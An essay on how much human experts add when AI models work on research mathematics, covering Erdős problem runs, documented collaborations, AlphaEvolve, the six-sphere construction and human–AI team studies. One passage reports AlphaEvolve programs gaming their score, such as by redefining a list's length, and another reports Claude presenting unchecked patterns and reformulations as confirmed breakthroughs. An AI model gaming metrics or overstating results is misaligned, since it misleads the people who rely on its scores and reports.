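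Even the problems that models were first to solve may have stayed open more from neglect than from difficulty. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, writes in his paper with Adamczewski that many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. He makes an exception for a few famous ones, including the unit distance conjecture. Any suitable expert might have been able to solve the feasible problems on such a list in a week, with or without a model.

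### The hardest Erdős problems

In August 2026, Bloom chose a harder set, the most interesting and difficult of 652 open problems. Each would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved it. The problems became 68 conjectures in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom gave each of five models one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours and no human guidance. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%. The other four, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none.

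The 3% is close to the 2.5% from May, but the problems were far harder this time. The rate also depends on an arbitrary cost limit. Astra settled a third conjecture in the same run, but Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count it because it cost $405. The scores may also understate mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and then fail to express it in Lean.

That third conjecture was problem 1, which dates from 1931 and which Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum. The powers of 2 have this property, as in 1, 2, 4 and 8, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, which have a smaller maximum. Erdős conjectured that the largest of *n* such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. Astra showed that the largest number can be as small a fraction of 2^*n* as you like.

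Adamczewski and Bloom then let Astra try again, often with a larger budget and a different setup. These attempts cost over $220,000 in all and raised the total to five.

| Erdős problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
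| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | Unsolved | 0 of 172 | |

These extra attempts are more informative than the headline score. Astra solved two of the problems every time, three some of the time, and most of the rest never, at least with these budgets. The 3% rate therefore mainly reflects how many problems of each kind Bloom happened to choose. It doesn't mean that Astra has a small chance on every problem and that about 30 attempts at any of them would usually produce a proof.

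### What an expert might have added

None of these studies repeated the runs with an expert, so none measured how much an expert would help. A high unaided rate does limit how many more problems an expert could help solve. ProofCouncil solved nine of ten problems in the third round of First Proof, so an expert could have added at most one. The range of possible improvement is much wider when the unaided rate is low. On Bloom's 68 conjectures, an expert might raise Astra's score from 3% to 30%, or might add no solutions, since mathematicians had already studied most of these problems extensively and may have had no better approach to suggest.

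Some of the referees' reports from the second round suggest how much help a person would have needed to give. Problem 3 was about coins that each land heads with probability *p* and have weights adding up to 1. The task was to find every *p* for which, whatever the weights, the coins landing heads have a total weight of at least *p* with probability at least *p*. ProofCouncil proved this for *p* = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for some other values, which was enough to pass. But it missed the link to a well-known conjecture about sums of real numbers, which could have led it to a published theorem covering every *p* up to 10^−46. A mathematician who knew the conjecture could have named it in one line.

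ProofCouncil's proof for problem 10, about operator algebras, took the right approach but needed major revisions. One referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to fix it. An expert could probably have turned this failure into a pass, though more by repairing the proof than by steering the search. The best submission on Guth's problem had some of his ideas but lacked the most novel one. Anyone who supplied that idea would have done the hardest part of the problem for the model.

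The repeated attempts on Bloom's conjectures show how an expert could get too much credit for a proof. Astra proved problem 548 in one attempt out of three. If its true chance of success is one in three each time, a mathematician who gives it up to three attempts, with a useless suggestion after each failure, will get a proof about 70% of the time. She would naturally credit her last suggestion. Measuring how much she helped would require giving the model the same number of attempts without her.

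Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts, so even a brilliant expert could hardly have raised its success rate. She might have saved some money, since the runs cost between $47 and $271. If she had directed one of them, she could have written an honest and convincing account of how her choices led to the disproof, even though Astra succeeded every time without her.

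## What do experts contribute in collaborations that were written up?

An account of a collaboration is more useful if it includes the messages, because readers can then see what the model had worked out before the expert's input. *Accelerating mathematical research with language models* (Salim, 2025) includes much of the chat in which Salim and OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro worked out a lemma for his research. In the finished proof, he set the ideas that came mostly from the model in blue and his own in black.

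### One exchange, message by message

The lemma concerns convex functions, whose graphs curve upwards. Take a convex function φ and add *t* times a smooth bump *h*, where *t* is a small number. The sum *f* = φ + *th* may have humps and so not be convex. Let *g* be the largest convex function that never exceeds *f*, called the biconjugate of *f*. Its graph is like a string pulled tight against the graph of *f* from below, running straight beneath any hump. Salim wanted to show that the slope of *g* at almost any point *x* is the slope of φ plus *t* times the slope of *h*, apart from an error that shrinks faster than *t*.

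GPT-5 Pro first argued that *f* is convex throughout a small ball around *x*, so *g* and *f* are equal there. This is false in general. Even if φ curves upwards at *x*, it can have tiny straight stretches as close to *x* as you like, and even the slightest bump may make them curve downwards.

Salim asked the model to explain again why its inequality made the two functions equal near *x*. Its reply was a different claim, that *g* and *f* have the same value and slope at the single point *x* whenever *t* is below some threshold, which may depend on *x*. The error in Salim's formula would then be exactly zero. Salim calls this claim the key conjecture and says finding it was the hardest part of the work.

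According to his summary, the model proposed it after he had pointed out the mistake. In the printed chat, which is abridged, he had only asked for the step again by then, and he didn't explicitly object until three messages later. But even that request showed the model which step he doubted.

The model repeated its error after the correction. When Salim asked whether the curvature of φ has a positive lower bound near *x*, it correctly answered no and sketched a counterexample, but in its next answer it again claimed that *f* was convex on the whole ball.

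Salim made a mistake too. He told the model that he didn't trust its claim because he thought it would make *f* convex, but the claim was only about one point. The model explained this and kept the claim, although its proof was still wrong.

He then suggested a different approach, which was to look for a straight line that touches *f* at *x* and never rises above *f*. A line is convex, so *g* would have to lie between the line and *f*, and all three would meet at *x*. This is a clear example of expert direction, and the final proof uses it.

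The model proved that the tangent stays below *f* near *x*. Its estimate of how much *h* could lower the graph grew with the square of the distance, but for points outside the ball it kept using the value at the edge. If the ball has radius 1, the estimate at distance 10 is 100 times that value. When Salim pointed this out, the model switched to a better argument, based on the limited size of *h*, but in the same answer it gave the line the wrong slope.

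Salim completed the proof himself with a similar bound. Suppose a line with the correct slope passes through the graph of φ at *x*, and φ is at least 0.1 above the line everywhere on the edge of the ball. Because φ is convex, it stays at least 0.1 above the line outside the ball. If *h* lies between −1 and 1, its values at two points differ by at most 2, so adding *th* to φ can't close the gap as long as *t* is below 0.05.

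Salim says the model supplied the hardest idea, while he supplied the way to prove it and caught the errors. He also says the model sped up his work considerably, but that compares the pair with the expert alone. He reports only that the model alone mostly gave incorrect proofs when he asked for the result directly. This suggests GPT-5 Pro needed help in 2025, but it doesn't show how much of that help had to come from a mathematician.

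### Choosing the route

An expert also changed the approach after a proof failed in a project that used Bolzano, an open-source scaffold from Charles University. Bolzano runs several copies of a model on a problem in parallel. Another copy checks their work and updates the shared notes, and a person can add instructions between rounds. *Bolzano* (Balko, Grebík and colleagues, 2026) describes eight results obtained with the scaffold.

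One of them is about finding collisions. A program that turns every 100-bit string into a 99-bit string must give the same output for two different inputs, and the task is to find such a pair. Researchers already knew that several of these searches can be replaced by one if they are all prepared in advance. The question was whether this still holds when a later search depends on the answer to an earlier one.

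Bolzano constructed a task with two linked searches to show that it doesn't, at least when the solver can run the program but not read its code. Its proof went through a long list of cases and had flaws. An expert told it to "discard the case analysis strategy" and show instead that "useless" collisions, which give no information about the solution, almost always exist. Four rounds later, Bolzano had a mostly complete proof with no significant gaps.

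The advice very probably affected the outcome, because it named a specific mathematical idea and the proof followed that idea. We can't tell whether Bolzano needed the advice, because the four extra rounds also gave the system more computing time, and it might have dropped the case analysis by itself. Balko and colleagues write that guidance often leads to stronger results, but they don't compare this run with one that continued without the advice.

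The paper on Bolzano uses the Aletheia taxonomy to rate five of its eight results as essentially autonomous. One of the five is a theorem in game theory that Bolzano proved "after a human researcher pointed out the direction of the proof". Yet the paper rates a result in cryptography as a collaboration, partly because people had supplied the proof of a simpler case. Pointing out the direction of a proof should also count as expert direction, which leaves at most four of the eight results autonomous.

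In *AI Mathematician as a Partner in Advancing Mathematical Discovery*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked with their system AIM on a problem about composite materials that it had earlier failed to solve alone. Most such papers have no failed attempt by the system alone to compare with. The problem concerns an elastic material full of tiny, regularly spaced pockets of incompressible fluid. As the spacing ε shrinks, the mixture behaves more and more like a uniform material. The task, which belongs to a field called homogenization, was to find the equation for that uniform material and to bound the error from using it. In its earlier attempt, AIM, which has separate agents to explore, verify and revise, made progress but left a substantial gap.

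The researchers then split the problem into six parts. They did two by hand because AIM made errors with the symbols and in interpreting one of the constructions. For two more, AIM found suitable theorems or nearly complete proofs. AIM also found the right approach to the error bound, but people had to divide the work further and repair the details. The finished proof shows that the error is at most a constant times √ε, so making the spacing ε 100 times smaller makes the bound 10 times smaller.

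AIM's argument for the error bound relied on a property it had stated but couldn't prove. Proving it became the sixth part. An expert guessed that the property was true and suggested three tools that might prove it. AIM succeeded using one of them, Schauder theory, a body of methods for showing that solutions of such equations are smooth.

In their overview, Liu and colleagues say they gave AIM only the definitions of the tools, with no hints about the proof. But the prompts they print also include several lemmas adapted to this problem, with parts of their derivations. They may have given the definitions first and the lemmas later, but someone who read only the overview would still underestimate what the experts supplied.

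The earlier failure makes this the best evidence in any of these papers that experts made a difference. But the experts also wrote parts of the proof themselves and ran further experiments with AIM, so some of the improvement may have come from that extra work.

In other projects, the experts know the whole approach before they start. Ortiz, Raum and Richter (2026), in *Recursions for Mock Theta Functions*, wanted formulas linking the coefficients of certain series that Ramanujan introduced. In their first prompt, they told GPT-5.5 to combine the methods of two earlier papers and outlined each section of the new one. They print all 12 prompts. In one, they suggest writing a number as a difference times a sum, which turns a search for pairs of squares into a search for divisors. For example, if *b*² − *a*² = 24, then (*b* − *a*)(*b* + *a*) = 24. In another, they warn the model about a misprint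 in one of Raum's own papers.

There is little doubt that the experts chose the approach here. The model worked out the details, and the experts checked them. They also found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, could reproduce the complete argument. Once experts have specified an approach in this much detail, the choice of model may not matter much.

### Choosing and rewording the problem

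Experts using Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve do much of their directing by changing the question. The system uses a language model to write and alter programs, and it builds on those that score best on a measure the user must define. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 outside mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months, an average of about 200 each.

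One mathematician was looking for a small number of hyperplanes (flat slices through a space of many dimensions) that together cut all the edges of a shape. The search had stalled because near misses scored too low. The mathematician asked about partial scores but warned that cutting 99% of the edges is a very different problem from cutting all of them. A member of Google's team suggested a heavy penalty for missed edges, so that the search could pass through imperfect arrangements while still scoring perfect ones higher. The new score drew on the mathematician's understanding of the problem and the Google employee's understanding of the search.

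Users also had to close loopholes. One program raised its score by redefining the length of a list. Such failures can look like progress until someone inspects the result. One participant said that when they thought the system was doing well, it was often "cheating".

Bäuerle and colleagues call this repeated revision of the goal *intentmaking* and argue that experts should treat such systems as instruments to calibrate. They work at Google DeepMind and built the interface they studied. Their evidence consists of interviews, messages and usage logs, and includes no matching runs that kept the original score. Still, revising the goal can plausibly turn failure into success, because when a score rewards the wrong thing, more computing power may only produce better ways to exploit it.

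An earlier project shows that the person setting up the search need not be a specialist in the problem. In 2025, Terence Tao, Javier Gómez-Serrano and two DeepMind mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other 8. Gómez-Serrano said an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months, while his team, which lacked expertise in many of the fields, needed a day or two.

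The team also found that AlphaEvolve seemed to work better with encouragement such as "You can do this", though they don't know why. In their summary of the same project, Balko and colleagues write that expert hints made the search more efficient without clearly changing the best results it could reach. The hints there mainly saved computing time, which may not be true for proofs, where a hint can supply an idea that the model would otherwise never try.

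Models can revise problems too. Bolzano corrected a small error in the statement of one of its eight problems. In another, it disproved a conjecture and proposed a corrected version. Salim's key conjecture also changed the question by replacing a claim about a whole ball with a claim about one point.

Experts sometimes recognise a good result they didn't ask for. Jordan Ellenberg, Geordie Williamson and three other mathematicians used AlphaEvolve to look for large values of a quantity related to shuffling cards. Ellenberg noticed that the resulting program became much shorter when the number of cards was a power of 2. By studying that case, the group found huge hypercubes (higher-dimensional cubes) in a structure that mathematicians had known about for 50 years. AlphaEvolve had built the example without being told to look for hypercubes, but someone had to recognise them in it.

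### Catching errors and deciding when to stop

A non-expert can also direct a model successfully. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (Padhi, 2026) describes two months of work with Claude on problems posed by the mathematician Doron Zeilberger and his collaborators. Padhi and Claude solved five of the problems and made partial progress on two more. Padhi's only mathematical training at the time was one university course in multivariable calculus.

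One of the problems was about Chomp, a game played on a rectangular chocolate bar. Each bite removes a square and everything below it and to its right, and whoever takes the poisoned top-left square loses. Zeilberger and a co-author had pledged a $100 donation for a bar with at least three winning first bites. Padhi and Claude found a 10-by-42 bar that qualifies.

Claude supplied the ideas, the proofs and all the code. Padhi chose the problems, ran the programs on computers that Claude couldn't access, decided when to abandon an approach and caught many errors. He describes his main contribution as "adversarial rather than generative". He kept asking what known value Claude had checked a result against, what the output would look like if it were wrong, and how long a computation would take.

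The errors were often hard to see. One pattern in the Chomp data ran 1, 3, 5, 7, 9. Claude's formula gave 11 as the next value, but the true value is 12. Claude reported such patterns as confidently as identities it had verified symbolically. On another problem, a sign error spoiled two days of output before it was traced.

Claude also repeatedly hit an obstacle, restated the problem and then hit the same obstacle in different notation. Padhi stopped this by having Claude state what would prove each new approach wrong and keep a record of what they had already ruled out. On one of the two unsolved problems, Claude presented a series of reformulations as breakthroughs. Padhi and Claude gave up on these only when a calculation showed that every version involved a system of about 70,000 unknowns.

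Padhi concludes that Claude could not have obtained the results alone, and that an unsupervised run would have produced "a confident and substantially incorrect document". He has good evidence that Claude's unchecked output contained serious errors. But he didn't try an unsupervised run with a scaffold that could execute code, time a small case before a large one and test each method on a solved problem. These steps were some of his most useful interventions, and none of them requires advanced mathematics. His account shows that supervision helped, but it is also evidence that the supervisor doesn't have to be a trained mathematician.

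Some checking depends on mathematical training. In October 2025, Ernest Ryu, then a mathematician at UCLA, used ChatGPT to work on a question about an optimisation method that Yurii Nesterov had introduced in 1983. The model kept giving him incorrect proofs, but some contained correct steps that looked useful, and Ryu put those into the next prompt. After about 12 hours over three days, he had a proof of a simplified version, and he finished the full proof a few days later.

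"I had to play the role of the verifier," Ryu told Quanta Magazine, but he also chose what to build on. An automatic checker might have rejected each proof as a whole and lost the useful parts. Recognizing a promising step in a failed proof takes some knowledge of the subject, and a beginner with Padhi's questions would probably have missed it.

An expert's decision to stop a run seems to save time more often than it changes the result. An AlphaEvolve user who knew that −0.5 was the interesting value could see the score getting closer and judge that it would never reach it. Ending the run freed computing power for another attempt. On a fixed budget, that extra attempt could determine whether the project succeeds, but a simple rule that stops runs when progress is slow might do nearly as well as the expert.

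### Did later models need less help?

The collaborations described here mostly follow the expected pattern, in which people had to choose the approach less often as models improved. The most recent one concerns minimum spanning trees, the sets of links with the lowest total weight that connect every point in a network. An existing method had a running time that grows in proportion to the number of links, but it relied on random choices. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method that achieves the same growth rate without random choices.

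The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes researchers who wrote that the main ideas in their paper were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They describe their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

| Work | System and date | Who chose the route | Who checked the work |
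|---|---|---|---|
| Convex functions | GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | The model, then an expert | An expert |
| Composite materials | AIM, October 2025 | Mostly experts | AIM's verifiers and experts |
| Collisions | Bolzano, April 2026 | The model, then an expert | Bolzano's verifier and experts |
| Mock theta functions | GPT-5.5, June 2026 | Experts | Computer tests and experts |
| Combinatorics | Claude, August 2026 | The model, with a non-expert deciding what to drop | Computer tests and a non-expert |
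| Minimum spanning trees | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | The model, by the authors' account | Experts |

Six projects are too few to establish a trend, especially when the problems are so different. GPT-5.5 received far more direction than GPT-5 Pro because Ortiz and co-authors already knew how they wanted to prove their theorem.

Testing a late-2026 model on the older problems without help would be more informative, though the published proofs may now be in its training data. People still checked the work in all six projects, so there is less evidence that checking has become unnecessary.

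Shorter credit statements are harder to interpret. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper on a related network problem, says that GPT-6.2 Astra and other models "assisted with the development of some proofs". *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) credits the ideas behind two theorems to discussions with GPT-6 Astra. *Constructive Arboricity in Almost-Linear Time for Dense Graphs* (2026) is more precise and lists the sections that each model affected. But none of these papers' notes shows whether a person or a model suggested each idea. Even "minimal" intervention could include a decisive hint, since Ruth's four words about odd divisors would surely count as minimal.

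The people who write these accounts are also judging their own share of the work, as Alpöge did with the Riemann hypothesis, and they may not always know how much was theirs. The Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil and his colleagues arrived at a proof idea while working with a version of Google's Gemini, and he asked afterward, "Is it due to us? Is it due to the model?" The model had proved a simple case in a way that revealed a structure they hadn't seen. They used it to sketch the general proof, and the model filled in the details.

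Failed collaborations rarely become papers, so if experts often direct models toward approaches that fail, the published cases will make expert direction look more reliable than it is.

Measuring the value of an expert's hint would require repeating a successful project without the expert, and almost nobody does this. One of Bolzano's eight results comes fairly close. A researcher had proved that two properties of heaps, a way of storing data, are equivalent. Bolzano proved the same equivalence without the researcher's proof, then found and proved a stronger statement. Balko and colleagues classify the result as primarily human, presumably because the researcher proved the equivalence first.

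## Can an expert make a strong model do worse?

Even a good expert can lower a model's chance of success by sending every attempt down the same route. Suppose a problem has five plausible routes, only one of them leads to a proof, and an attempt on that route works half the time. A model that picks a route at random for each attempt succeeds one time in ten. Ruth, an expert, picks the right route 60% of the time, which triples the chance of success on a single attempt. But if she picks the wrong route, every attempt fails, so her chance of getting a proof can never rise above 60%, while the model alone can pass that with enough attempts.

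| Attempts | Model picks every route | Ruth picks one route for all attempts | Ruth's route for half, model picks for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 45% | 37% |
| 10 | 65% | 60% | 75% |
| 20 | 88% | 60% | 86% |

With ten attempts, Ruth does best by using her idea in five and leaving the model free in the other five. Her suggestion is good, and it does harm only when it stops the model from trying other approaches.

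These figures are based on the assumption that the model's choices vary between attempts, but they may vary less than assumed. On 56 of Bloom's hard Erdős conjectures, GPT-6 Astra failed in all 172 attempts, and it may have kept making the same bad choices. If so, it might try something different only when an expert suggests it.

### Overruling the model and slowing it down

We have no matched runs in which an expert lowered a model's success rate on research mathematics, but one published collaboration nearly lost a good idea. Salim misread GPT-5 Pro's key conjecture and told the model that he didn't trust it. A more compliant model might have dropped the conjecture. But Salim also caught several real errors in the same conversation, so never overruling the model would have failed too.

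Claude likewise discovered its August theorem about the zeta function because two subagents didn't follow the coordinator's advice. A mathematician who insisted on the same advice would have prevented the discovery.

Waiting for an expert also slows the model down. If an attempt takes 20 minutes and the model starts the next one immediately, it makes 72 attempts in a day. If it has to wait two hours after each attempt for a mathematician to read the result, it makes ten, even if she is available around the clock. To compensate, her comments would have to make each attempt about seven times as likely to succeed. They might well do that on a hard problem, but they can't on a problem the model already solves in one attempt out of three, because even certain success would only triple the rate.

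### A false theorem about the six-sphere

A wrong belief does the most damage when a whole field shares it, because switching experts doesn't help. The clearest recent example concerns the six-dimensional sphere, the set of points at distance 1 from the origin in seven-dimensional space.

In 1947 Heinz Hopf asked which spheres have a complex structure. Giving the six-sphere a complex structure means covering it with overlapping patches and labelling each point in a patch with three complex numbers. Where two patches overlap, the formulas that convert one set of labels into the other must be differentiable in the complex sense. The ordinary two-dimensional sphere has such a structure, and by the early 1950s mathematicians had ruled one out for every other sphere except the six-sphere. Over the following decades people proposed proofs that the six-sphere has one and proofs that it doesn't,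 but none held up.

On 23 August 2026, Alpöge announced that the six-sphere has a complex structure. He had used an internal version of Claude, which produced a manuscript of about 100 pages. Quanta Magazine suggests that mathematicians had struggled to find the structure partly because an influential 1996 paper asserted that it couldn't exist.

Campana, Demailly and Peternell actually made a narrower claim in *The algebraic dimension of compact complex threefolds with vanishing second Betti number*. They concluded that if the six-sphere had a complex structure, every meromorphic function on it would be constant. (A meromorphic function looks locally like a ratio of two complex-differentiable functions.) This did not rule out a complex structure, but it meant that there would be hardly any functions to study it with.

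Their argument used the Euler characteristic, which for a surface cut into polygons is the number of corners minus edges plus faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, and so does any division of an ordinary sphere into polygons, while a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, always gives 0. The definition extends to higher dimensions, and the six-sphere also has Euler characteristic 2. Campana and his co-authors argued that a space of the relevant kind with a non-constant meromorphic function must have Euler characteristic 0, so the six-sphere couldn't have such a function.

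The structure that Alpöge and Claude found does have a non-constant meromorphic function. In a shorter proof, *Complex structures on S^6* (Engel, 2026) explains that their space maps onto an ordinary sphere, so any non-constant meromorphic function on that sphere gives one on the whole space. A torus of four real dimensions lies above every point of the ordinary sphere except three. The tori contribute nothing to the Euler characteristic, and neither do the pieces above two of the three remaining points. The piece above the third contributes 2, which is the Euler characteristic of a six-sphere.

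The false claim had already survived one correction. In a corrigendum under the same title, Campana and colleagues (2019) wrote that a lemma in their paper "happens to be incorrect in general", but they used new arguments to reach the same conclusion about the six-sphere. In May 2026, *The complex structure on the six dimensional sphere* (Etesi, 2026), which proposes a different construction, still described the restriction as something that had been known for some time.

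In *Fibrations on the 6-sphere and Clemens threefolds*, Honda and Viaclovsky (2024) proved that a complex six-sphere could not be arranged in layers over a complex surface, which has two complex dimensions. They left open whether it could be arranged in layers over a complex curve, which has one complex dimension. An ordinary sphere is one such curve. According to Liu and Rollenske (2026), in *Yet Another Family of Complex Structures on S^6*, only a few experts knew that this possibility remained, because of a gap in the literature. Liu and Rollenske learned of it from Viaclovsky after the announcement.

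A geometer who trusted the 1996 result would have had good reason to tell a model not to look for layers over a curve, which would have excluded the construction that worked. This case is hypothetical, because an expert directed the successful project too. Engel describes the manuscript as the work of Claude "under the direction of" Alpöge, and adds in a footnote that nobody has documented how the two interacted. In Bischoff and Howlett (2026), *AI solves 79-year-old math mystery of six-dimensional spheres*, the Marburg mathematician Ilka Agricola complains that with such announcements one doesn't know how many prompts or how much human fine-tuning the result took.

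We therefore can't tell who decided to ignore the published restriction, or whether anyone did so deliberately. The manuscript discusses the conflict with the 1996 paper, but Claude could have noticed that conflict after finding the construction. Alpöge is mainly a number theorist, so he may never have held the belief. The case shows how a shared mistake can hold back a field, but it doesn't show that expert direction made a model do worse.

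It also doesn't show that a model working alone would have avoided the mistake. Models learn from published papers and look them up during a run, so a false theorem can mislead them as easily as it misleads a person. ChatGPT also tends to cite theorems that aren't in the papers it names, as seen in First Proof.

The 1996 paper cannot explain the whole delay either. When it appeared, mathematicians had already failed to settle the question for almost fifty years, and the few who knew about the gap didn't find the structure. Progress was fast once mathematicians had an example to imitate. Liu and Rollenske found a second family "more due to luck than systematic explorations", and they report that a computer search by Engel found at least seventeen more. In *Combs and complex structures on the six-sphere*, Viaclovsky (2026) built further structures from the original one.

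Liu and Rollenske's account of their work with ChatGPT also shows how a narrow question can hold a search back. They were adapting Engel's construction, which replaces some of the exceptional pieces, each with a whole number called its multiplicity. Their first version contained a loop that couldn't shrink to a point, which never happens on a six-sphere. A smaller multiplicity removed the loop but left unwanted holes of another kind. They then tried replacing an ordinary torus instead, but this didn't help until they asked whether *any* multiplicity would give a six-sphere. They learned that zero, which they hadn't tried, would work. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that an expert may do better by asking a model about a whole range of options than by specifying each one in turn.

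### What experiments on human–AI teams found

Outside mathematics, many experiments have tested whether a person makes an AI system perform worse. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone covered 370 effects from 106 of these experiments, published between 2020 and 2023. It expressed each effect in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, an effect of 0.2 is 2 points.

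The human–AI pairs scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two was better alone. The type of task mattered. In decision tasks, such as classifying an image or judging whether a review is fake, the pairs scored 0.27 lower than the better partner. In creation tasks, such as writing text, they scored 0.19 higher, though that gain could be due to chance. Only about a tenth of the effects came from creation tasks.

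Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered even more. When people were better, adding the AI improved their performance by about half a standard deviation, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance by about the same amount. The fake hotel review and bird identification tasks fit this pattern. This is likely because the person usually made the final decision, and people who are worse at a task are often also worse at judging when to trust the AI.

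A medical trial by Goh and colleagues, published in the same month as the meta-analysis, found that doctors using a language model did much worse than the model alone. Fifty doctors worked through written cases, and half of them could use GPT-4. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% for the doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone, with a prompt the researchers wrote, scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

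Mathematical research only partly resembles these experiments, so the results don't necessarily mean that experts would start to do harm once models overtook them. Choosing a route to a proof is a decision, but writing the proof is closer to a creation task. Most of the experiments also allowed only one answer per question, so a doctor who rejected a correct diagnosis lost the point. A mathematician who rejects a correct lemma can return to it later, or have another copy of the model pursue it in the meantime. She can also ask the model for a proof, which is a much better reason to trust it than a confident diagnosis would be.

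### Advanced chess

Chess has a longer history of teams of humans and computers, and people often cite it as evidence that such a team beats either alone. After losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov promoted advanced chess, in which both players could consult a computer. He played the first such match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in 1998, and they drew 3–3. A month earlier, he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers. The computers seem to have cancelled much of Kasparov's advantage. The match doesn't show whether either man improved on his computer, because no computer played alone in León.

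In 2005, two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online chess tournament open to any combination of people and computers. They used three ordinary computers and finished ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov concluded in a 2010 essay in *The New York Review of Books* that weak players with a good process could beat both a strong computer alone and strong players with a worse process.

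The victory is well documented, but Kasparov inferred his explanation of it from one tournament. Nobody ran the same programs on the same three computers without the amateurs. Their skill seems to have been knowing which program to trust in which position, and software might have learned to do that.

The evidence for later years is thin. The writer Kevin Kelly reported in *Wired* that mixed teams won 53 games at a 2014 event and engines (chess programs) playing alone won 42. Those totals mean little without the number of games each side played. An engine without a human reportedly won a similar event in 2017. In top-level correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may use engines, the great majority of games now end in draws. Some of those players say they still improve on their engines' choices. They may be right, but an edge is hard to demonstrate when good play nearly always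 leads to a draw.

The early success of mixed teams was real, but their edge over the best engines has since become very small or disappeared, and no controlled test shows when this happened. The reason for the decline is fairly clear. When a much weaker player disagrees with an engine, the engine is nearly always right. The player can only help by recognising the rare exceptions, which become rarer and harder to spot as the engine improves.

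### Will mathematics follow chess?

If mathematics followed chess, expert direction would help for some years, then make little difference, and finally do harm whenever experts insisted on their own ideas. The differences between mathematics and chess make the third stage avoidable and could delay the second.

An expert's bad decision can do less harm in mathematics than in chess, where a move can't be taken back, because proofs can be easy to check. If she sends one group of agents in a hopeless direction and another group finds a proof, Lean will still accept the proof, and she has only wasted some money. But easy checking also leaves her less to contribute, because catching errors is one of the most useful things experts have done in published collaborations. Boris Alexeev at OpenAI had a Lean version of the six-sphere proof around the time Engel posted his explanation, four days after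 the announcement, while specialists were still trying to understand the original manuscript.

Mathematics has a larger search space than chess, which favours experts for longer. A typical chess position has a few dozen legal moves, and an engine can at least briefly check them all. A mathematician can use a theorem from any field or define a new object, so a good sense of where to look is worth more. But the expert's sense may not be better than the model's. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) points out that the disproof of the unit distance conjecture used methods from algebraic number theory that specialists in such problems didn't usually use. One of those specialists might have steered the model towards more familiar tools. A number theorist might have steered it straight to the answer, so an expert's advantage depends on knowing the right subject, and nobody may know in advance which subject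 that is.

Parts of mathematics already look more like chess. Once Engel had a working method for constructing complex structures on the six-sphere, he could have a computer go through the variations. Human judgment about which variation to try next adds little when the computer can try them all.

The biggest difference between chess and mathematics is that mathematicians have to choose which questions are worth pursuing. A chess player never has to decide whether checkmate matters, but mathematicians disagree about which theorems do, and a proof checker can't settle the disagreement. Because the choice depends partly on what people want to understand, experts may keep making it long after they have stopped helping the model find proofs.

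## How could the two contributions be separated?

To measure what an expert adds, researchers have to give the model the same problems with and without her help, and count the failures as well as the successes. Nobody seems to have published such a trial on research mathematics, but several groups have run parts of one, with other kinds of help or on easier problems. Their results show what a full trial would have to get right.

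### Four conditions

Success should mean the same thing in every condition, namely a proof that Lean or a referee accepts, found within a fixed compute budget. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* compares its own system with five others on the third round of First Proof, but a language model judged that system's proofs, while referees scored the other five. The paper warns that the two measures aren't comparable.

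Suppose a trial produced the following rates, which are invented.

| Condition | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 10% |
| Model with neutral encouragement | 15% |
| Model with expert | 40% |
| Expert without model | 5% |

The expert working without the model uses no computing power, so she needs a time limit instead.

The pair solved 40% of the problems, the model alone 10%, and the expert alone 5%. The expert therefore adds 30 points to the model alone, and the model adds 35 points to the expert alone. These gains sum to 65 points, more than the pair's 40, because both include the 25 points (40 − 10 − 5) that appear only when the expert and the model work together. Each gain is correct on its own, since removing either the expert or the model would lose those 25 points.

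So these rates don't determine what percentage of the credit belongs to the expert. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides such a total by averaging what each party adds when it comes first and when it comes second. It gives the expert 17.5 points and the model 22.5. The rule guarantees that the shares add up to 40, but none of these comparisons would show a change of either size.

The gap between the expert's 40% and the encouraged model's 15%, coincidentally also 25 points, is more useful. It isolates the mathematical content of what the expert typed, provided the encouraged model gets as many messages, attempts and tokens as the directed one. A timer should send the encouragement so that it can't reveal anyone's judgment of the model's work.

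I would add a fifth condition in which the expert may only report errors. Catching errors was a large part of what experts did in the published collaborations, and this condition would show how much of the 25 points remains when they can't suggest a route.

The pair should also beat a baseline in which the model and the expert work separately and submit whichever proof passes the checker. If their successes are independent, at least one of them succeeds on 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 14.5% of the problems. Only the gain above that figure comes from working together.

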